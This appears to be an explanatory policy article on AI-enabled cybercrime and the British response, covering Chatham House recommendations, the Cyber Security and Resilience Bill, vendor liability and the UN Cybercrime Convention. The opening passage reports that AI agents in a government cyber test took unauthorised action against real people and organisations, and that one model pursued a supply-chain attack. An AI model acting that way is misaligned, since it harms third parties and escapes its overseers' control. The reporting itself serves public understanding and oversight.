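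The remaining problem is reliability. A hospital can't let an AI agent shut down systems on a mistaken suspicion, whereas an attacker may not care what else breaks. The JADEPUFFER attack failed as extortion but still destroyed its victim's data. AISI has itself seen how hard these systems are to control. It disclosed that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In October, it examined why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack (an attack through software or suppliers that the victim trusts).

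Martin and Withers disagree less than their conclusions might suggest. Both think defenders can keep up if they invest. Martin mainly fears that more people will obtain powerful tools, while Withers worries more about what those tools will do for attackers who are already well funded.

### Could AI cause a cascading cyber crisis?

In October 2025 Chatham House published a warning about a cascading cyber crisis, in which attacks spread from one sector to others that depend on it. In the writer's scenario, state-linked groups and criminals hit energy, finance, healthcare and transport together, essential services fail, and economic activity stops. The writer considered this "no longer a theoretical exercise" because the capabilities and motives already existed.

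Three attacks on British companies that year show how disruption spreads. Attacks on Marks & Spencer and the Co-op temporarily closed shops, badly disrupted distribution and emptied shelves. Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped production for five weeks and needed a government-backed loan package. A carmaker that isn't building cars needs few parts, and small suppliers rarely have the money to wait. If enough of them fail, the carmaker will have trouble restarting even after it has repaired its computers.

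Criminals, including some in Britain, allegedly carried out the three attacks, and investigators were examining a possible Russian link to the one on JLR. The Chatham House writer does not mention AI playing a part in any of them, although the same comment discusses AI as a growing threat. The attacks are therefore evidence of how much businesses depend on one another, but not of what AI adds. They were also much smaller than the imagined crisis. Each disrupted one company and the businesses around it, and none cut off power or closed hospitals.

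Martin's equilibrium makes the worst version of the scenario less likely. States have reasons to hold back outside a major confrontation, and criminals who want a ransom gain little from bringing down the whole economy. Transport would stop, but it should stop safely. Hospitals, however, would be in real danger, and states might stop holding back in a major confrontation. The simultaneous attack the writer describes is most plausible then, with criminals joining in for money or on a government's behalf.

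Withers's argument about automation matters most here. A state that wanted to hit four sectors on the same day would now have to break into all of them in advance and keep its access secret, perhaps for years. If AI cut the preparation to days, the state could start preparing after the confrontation began. AISI's results make this easier to imagine than it was in October 2025, when no model had completed either simulated attack, but the results come from undefended networks.

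The NCSC now expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, and NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses in place. This forecast is narrower than Chatham House's scenario, because a single AI-assisted attack on a water company would fulfil it. Whether the disruption then spread would depend on how long the company's customers could manage without its service.

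## What do Hakmeh and Chatham House ask governments and companies to do?

In its October 2025 comment, Chatham House asks the British government to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, spend more on national cyber capabilities, from the NCSC to the police, and expand its support for small and medium-sized firms. None of these steps is specific to AI. It is unconfirmed whether Hakmeh wrote the comment.

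### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The bill would revise outdated rules for essential services. The current regulations, from 2018, apply to energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital services. But an attacker can also reach a hospital through the company that runs its computers. The bill would add duties for data centres, critical suppliers and managed service providers (companies that run IT systems for other organisations), according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026).

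These organisations would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, as Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains. Both the regulator and the NCSC would receive the notifications. The duty would also cover serious breaches that haven't yet interrupted a service, which matters because intruders often wait before doing damage.

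Suppose a managed service provider discovers an intruder at 9 am on a Monday. Its first notification is due by 9 am on Tuesday and its full report by 9 am on Thursday. It doesn't have to work out which customers the incident has probably harmed, and tell them, until after the full report. An automated attack could be over long before then, so the reports would probably do more to warn other organisations than to save the first victims. Customers may also distrust the warning, because a genuine notice asking them to change their passwords looks a lot like phishing.

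When Chatham House published the comment, the government still hadn't introduced the bill it had announced 15 months earlier. It did so three weeks later, on 12 November 2025. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that the government had to carry the bill over into a new parliamentary session in May 2026. The Lords received it in June, and MPs considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The bill was then close to becoming law, with the Lords due to return to it on 7 December.

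A more serious problem is the bill's narrow scope. Joseph Jarnecki and Jamie MacColl of RUSI point out in The House's *Cyber-hacks are eroding our economy* (2026) that it would initially cover only about 2,000 organisations. Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover are not among them. The comment cites the attacks on these three companies to show why Britain must act, yet the law it puts first would not apply to any of them. They might benefit indirectly if an attacker came through an IT supplier covered by the bill. The narrow scope is deliberate. "We regulate only where we must," the government said of the existing rules in a speech presenting the bill, according to Westminster Brief.

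### Money for national cyber capabilities

The second recommendation rests on the view that public agencies' resources have not kept pace with the threat. Murray (2026) told Parliament in *2026 Statement on the Government Cyber Action Plan* that the government's January 2026 plan for the public sector's own defences was backed by more than £210 million. According to RUSI's *Britain Debuts Early Revamp of Government Cyber Action Plan* (2026), MacColl saw more urgency than before but doubted that the measures and funding could make a difference.

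The October budget added £154 million. In *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, Alexander Martin (2026) reports that £70 million of this will pay for a new NCSC centre that uses AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million will start Cyber Shield, an NCSC project in which AI agents find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. The NCSC already scans British systems and warns their owners, and the budget does not explain how the new centre will differ.

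There is some evidence that this kind of work gets flaws fixed as well as found. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a ministerial statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) says two pilot programmes used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 participating departments. These departments could act on what they found, whereas Project Glasswing often had to wait for volunteers. Narayan does not say how serious the flaws were.

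Neither of the two large budget projects funds police work, although the comment also included a request for law enforcement funding. Hakmeh and Saunders had argued that prevention at scale can give a better return than investigation, so favouring the NCSC is defensible, but scanning for software flaws doesn't help trace stolen payments.

### Support for small firms

Small firms seldom have security staff or much spare cash, so the comment recommends that the government expand its existing programmes for them, with technical help and financial incentives.

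The technical side has grown a little. Cyber Essentials is a government-backed certificate for organisations that have basic protections against the most common attacks. Assessors awarded 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, up from 59,090 in the year to March, according to the government's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (DSIT, 2026). Firms can also have a free 30-minute session with an adviser, which is long enough to identify a few obvious problems but not to fix them.

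The government is encouraging large companies to require Cyber Essentials from their suppliers. This gives small firms a strong commercial reason to improve their security but leaves them to pay for it. The newsletter announces no new financial incentive.

### Why guidance to boards is not enough

A week before the comment appeared, the Chancellor and other senior ministers wrote to the heads of Britain's 350 largest listed companies, urging them to improve their security. The comment calls such guidance important but says many companies will keep treating security as a cost unless the government adds regulation, incentives and enforcement.

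An example with invented figures shows why a well-run company might ignore the letter. Suppose a manufacturer has a 5% chance each year of a serious attack, which would cost the company £50 million and its suppliers and customers another £100 million. Better security would reduce the chance to 2% and cost £2 million a year. It would save the manufacturer an average of only £1.5 million a year in losses, less than the security costs. Including suppliers' and customers' losses, the average saving would be £4.5 million. The letter wouldn't change these figures, but a £20 million fine for firms that suffer an attack after neglecting their security would make the spending worthwhile for the manufacturer.

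The government has since tried another voluntary measure, the Cyber Resilience Pledge. Companies that sign it promise to make security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's free warning service and require Cyber Essentials in their supply chains. The pledge had 60 signatories at its launch in July 2026 and more than 140 by September. It has no enforcement mechanism, and the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover were absent at the launch, according to SC Media's *UK government launches Cyber Resilience Pledge with M&S and Capita signing up* (2026). Marks & Spencer did sign, but its board had already seen what an attack costs, and the companies that most need persuading are probably the least likely to volunteer.

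### RUSI and the case for vendor liability

MacColl and Jarnecki of RUSI share this diagnosis and want the government to go further. In *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*, they argue that voluntary guidance, rules for critical infrastructure and targeted support have not meaningfully reduced harm. They cite a government estimate that cyber incidents cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year. They would make boards legally accountable for cyber risk, require companies to report on it, and charge regulated organisations an annual fee to pay for enforcement.

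Their article in The House also calls for liability for technology vendors. A company that sells insecure software often bears little of the cost when criminals exploit it, and buyers can't easily judge a product's security before they pay. If sellers had to compensate victims, secure design would become cheaper than insecure design. Chatham House's three steps are mostly ways for users of technology to protect themselves, whereas vendor liability would change the products they buy.

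The idea has begun to enter official policy. In the October budget, the British government promised a consultation in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit", in a single bullet point of a 166-page document. Alexander Martin describes it as the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government. The EU is well ahead. Under its Cyber Resilience Act, regulators will be able to fine a company that makes insecure products up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's main duties start in December 2027. Separate EU rules will make producers liable for defective software without proof of fault, including defects caused by missing security updates.

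The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, has argued that such measures would stifle innovation. An objection that is harder to answer is that nobody has settled how much care a software maker should have to take. American proposals stalled for years over this. It would once have seemed unfair to blame a developer for a flaw that experts had missed for 27 years, like the one Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD. But if an AI model can find such flaws at a modest price, a large vendor that never runs one looks careless. The same standard would be harsh on the volunteers who maintain much open-source software.

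Liability would also do little about customers who don't install updates. The bill's duties on operators are better suited to that problem, so the two approaches complement each other. Neither depends on AI having transformed cybercrime. MacColl expects ransomware gangs to change slowly, as he and Lyne argue in their commentary, but he still favours much stronger intervention.

### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

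A country can't enforce its laws against a gang abroad without help from the country where the gang operates. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Hanoi two days after the comment appeared, is meant to provide that help. States that join must criminalize certain conduct, give investigators specified powers and cooperate on cases. Cooperation is mandatory only for serious crimes, those with a maximum sentence of four years or more, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)*.

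More than 70 countries signed in Hanoi, and others can sign until 31 December 2026. But a signature alone doesn't bind a country to the treaty's terms. The Convention takes effect 90 days after 40 states ratify it. Kulesza (2026) noted in *When law finally arrives, technology already moved on* that it was still far from taking effect in April 2026.

The comment urges Britain to champion the treaty's aims but expects limited results. States that host or tolerate major cybercrime operations, especially Russia, are unlikely to cooperate fully. The treaty also does not address insecure systems and poor preparation at home. Russia first proposed the treaty in 2017 as an alternative to the Council of Europe's older Budapest Convention.

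Kulesza adds that requests for legal help take weeks, while criminals can move cryptocurrency out of reach in minutes. Kulesza's main example is the fraud compounds of Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, which took an estimated $9.9 billion in 2024. Scammers there often build a false romance with a victim, then steer the victim to a fake investment site. Every stage of this fraud is a crime under the Convention, but that hasn't made the people running the compounds any easier to arrest. By April, Cambodia had signed the Convention but not ratified it.

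The Convention can cover AI-assisted offences because it deals with conduct, whatever tool the offender uses. A romance scam is still fraud if a chatbot writes the messages. The weak point is evidence, because investigators usually ask a service provider for records, and no provider has them when an offender runs an open model on their own computer. Kulesza makes this point about AI-generated child abuse images, and it applies equally to phishing messages or malware produced the same way.

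#### Human rights objections

The main fear is that governments will use the Convention to pursue their critics abroad. Many older agreements on legal assistance require dual criminality, so a state helps only if the conduct is a crime in both countries. *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Anjum, 2026) says that the Convention lacks that safeguard and sets a high threshold for refusing to cooperate. A government could make a vague offence such as "spreading false information" punishable by four years in prison, then ask another state for data on an exiled journalist. Article 6 says that nothing in the Convention permits the suppression of human rights, but the Convention's opponents doubt that this general clause is enough.

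Chatham House raised similar concerns in a 2023 explainer, during the negotiations. It wanted the text to include several specific references to human rights, and warned that a broad treaty could criminalize security researchers who break into systems to find flaws. That risk matters more now that defenders need people to check large numbers of AI-discovered flaws.

Hakmeh discussed the treaty on Chatham House's podcast in February 2024, while states were still negotiating it, but the episode's description does not include her view. In a paper later that year, she and Saunders warned that governments use vague cybercrime laws to censor speech. The treaty's critics make a similar argument, although the paper's warning is about national laws. The warning does not mean she opposes the Convention, since her team supported negotiators throughout the process. Several signatories likewise say they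 joined to influence how the Convention works and do not endorse every provision.

That influence is still worth having. In January 2026 negotiators failed to agree on rules for the treaty's governing conference. Under the current draft, outside groups could not mention the situation in a particular country, so a rights group could attend but not say which government was abusing the treaty. Talks resume in January 2027, and states must also take up a supplementary protocol that could add offences.

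### Middle powers and access to advanced models

Chatham House's June 2026 comment is about governments that have to defend themselves against AI they can't build. As with the October comment, it is unconfirmed whether Hakmeh wrote it. The writer worries that American companies decide who may use the most capable cyber models. Britain's AISI had tested Mythos Preview, and the EU had received offers of access, but most governments and central banks had no access. They could neither use the models for defence nor judge what attackers might soon be able to do.

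The writer sees two options. A country can align itself with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access. The writer concedes that this has merit, because the next comparable model will probably come from one of those two countries. But alignment doesn't guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis, and some countries would regard it as a loss of sovereignty. The alternative, which the writer prefers, is coordination among middle powers. In practice this would involve several measures:

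- Crisis response: an existing network for sharing information about AI risks, whose members include the EU, Britain, Kenya and Japan, would also support rapid response teams that can work across borders.
- Information-sharing: governments and companies would form groups to exchange warnings, as the cybersecurity industry already does.
- Bargaining: countries would negotiate with AI companies as a bloc, using the companies' need for customers' trust and their interest in avoiding widespread disruption.
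- Backchannels: Switzerland, Singapore or Britain would host discreet lines of communication for use if an AI-related cyber crisis broke out, especially if talks between Washington and Beijing stalled.

The writer draws these lessons partly from a 2017 attack in which a self-spreading program hit more than 200,000 computers and disrupted hospitals across England until a young researcher found a way to switch it off. In such an emergency, a government needs to know whom to believe and whom to call. A network that countries set up beforehand could help with both, even if no member had the best AI model.

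It is less clear that coordination would win access. Anthropic extended Glasswing to more than 15 countries in June, but that was the company's decision. Britain has protected its position mainly through direct dealings, an approach closer to alignment than to bargaining as a bloc. Narayan says officials worked with the AI companies and the American government to keep AISI's access to models before release, and AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October.

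British law may also restrict the information-sharing that the comment recommends. The government proposes to limit international sharing under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The limit protects sensitive reports about British weaknesses, but it would exclude some of the partners the writer has in mind, such as Japan, Kenya and Singapore.

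### Duties on AI developers

Neither Chatham House comment proposes a legal duty for the companies that build AI models. The October comment directs its demands at the government and businesses that might become victims. The June comment relies on AI companies' self-interest and says middle powers can't prevent a crisis by regulating in advance. It also describes a US executive order that asks developers to voluntarily let government agencies test models for 30 days before release.

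The British government has gone further than either comment. On 19 October 2026 it proposed an amendment to the bill to help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the clause, argues that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests and impose sanctions. In Smith's reading, a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company used its model. The amendment would give ministers powers, but later regulations would set the duties after consultation.

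Smith worries that such powers would delay access to American models, and cites research that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States. This is a real drawback by the standards of the June comment, which aims to avoid late access. But 7% is a modest share, and the figure doesn't show how many of those models mattered for security.

Developers could also be held liable under product liability law. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is consulting until January on whether to treat software and AI systems as products under consumer protection law. Even if they counted as products, it would be difficult to prove a model defective on the grounds that a criminal used it to write a phishing message, since the same model writes ordinary business emails.

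### Fraud

Most of these proposals protect organisations from intrusion and would do little to stop AI-enabled fraud. In the Arup case, criminals persuaded an employee to send them $25 million. A law on the security of essential networks, a software patch or earlier access to Mythos Preview would not have stopped the payment. Cyber Essentials might help a small firm if a scam depended on a stolen password, but not if a cloned voice convinced its bookkeeper to pay a false invoice.

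The UN Convention covers fraud most directly, but it works after the money has gone and depends on cooperation from states that may not give it. In Britain, Narayan's October statement lists deepfakes that "defraud people out of their money" first among AI harms, but its new measures instead concern model testing, government systems, essential services and AI agents that go out of control. Stopping fraud would mean acting on the payment itself, by delaying unusual transfers, making a second check by telephone or freezing suspect accounts faster. Neither Chatham House comment asks banks to do any of these.
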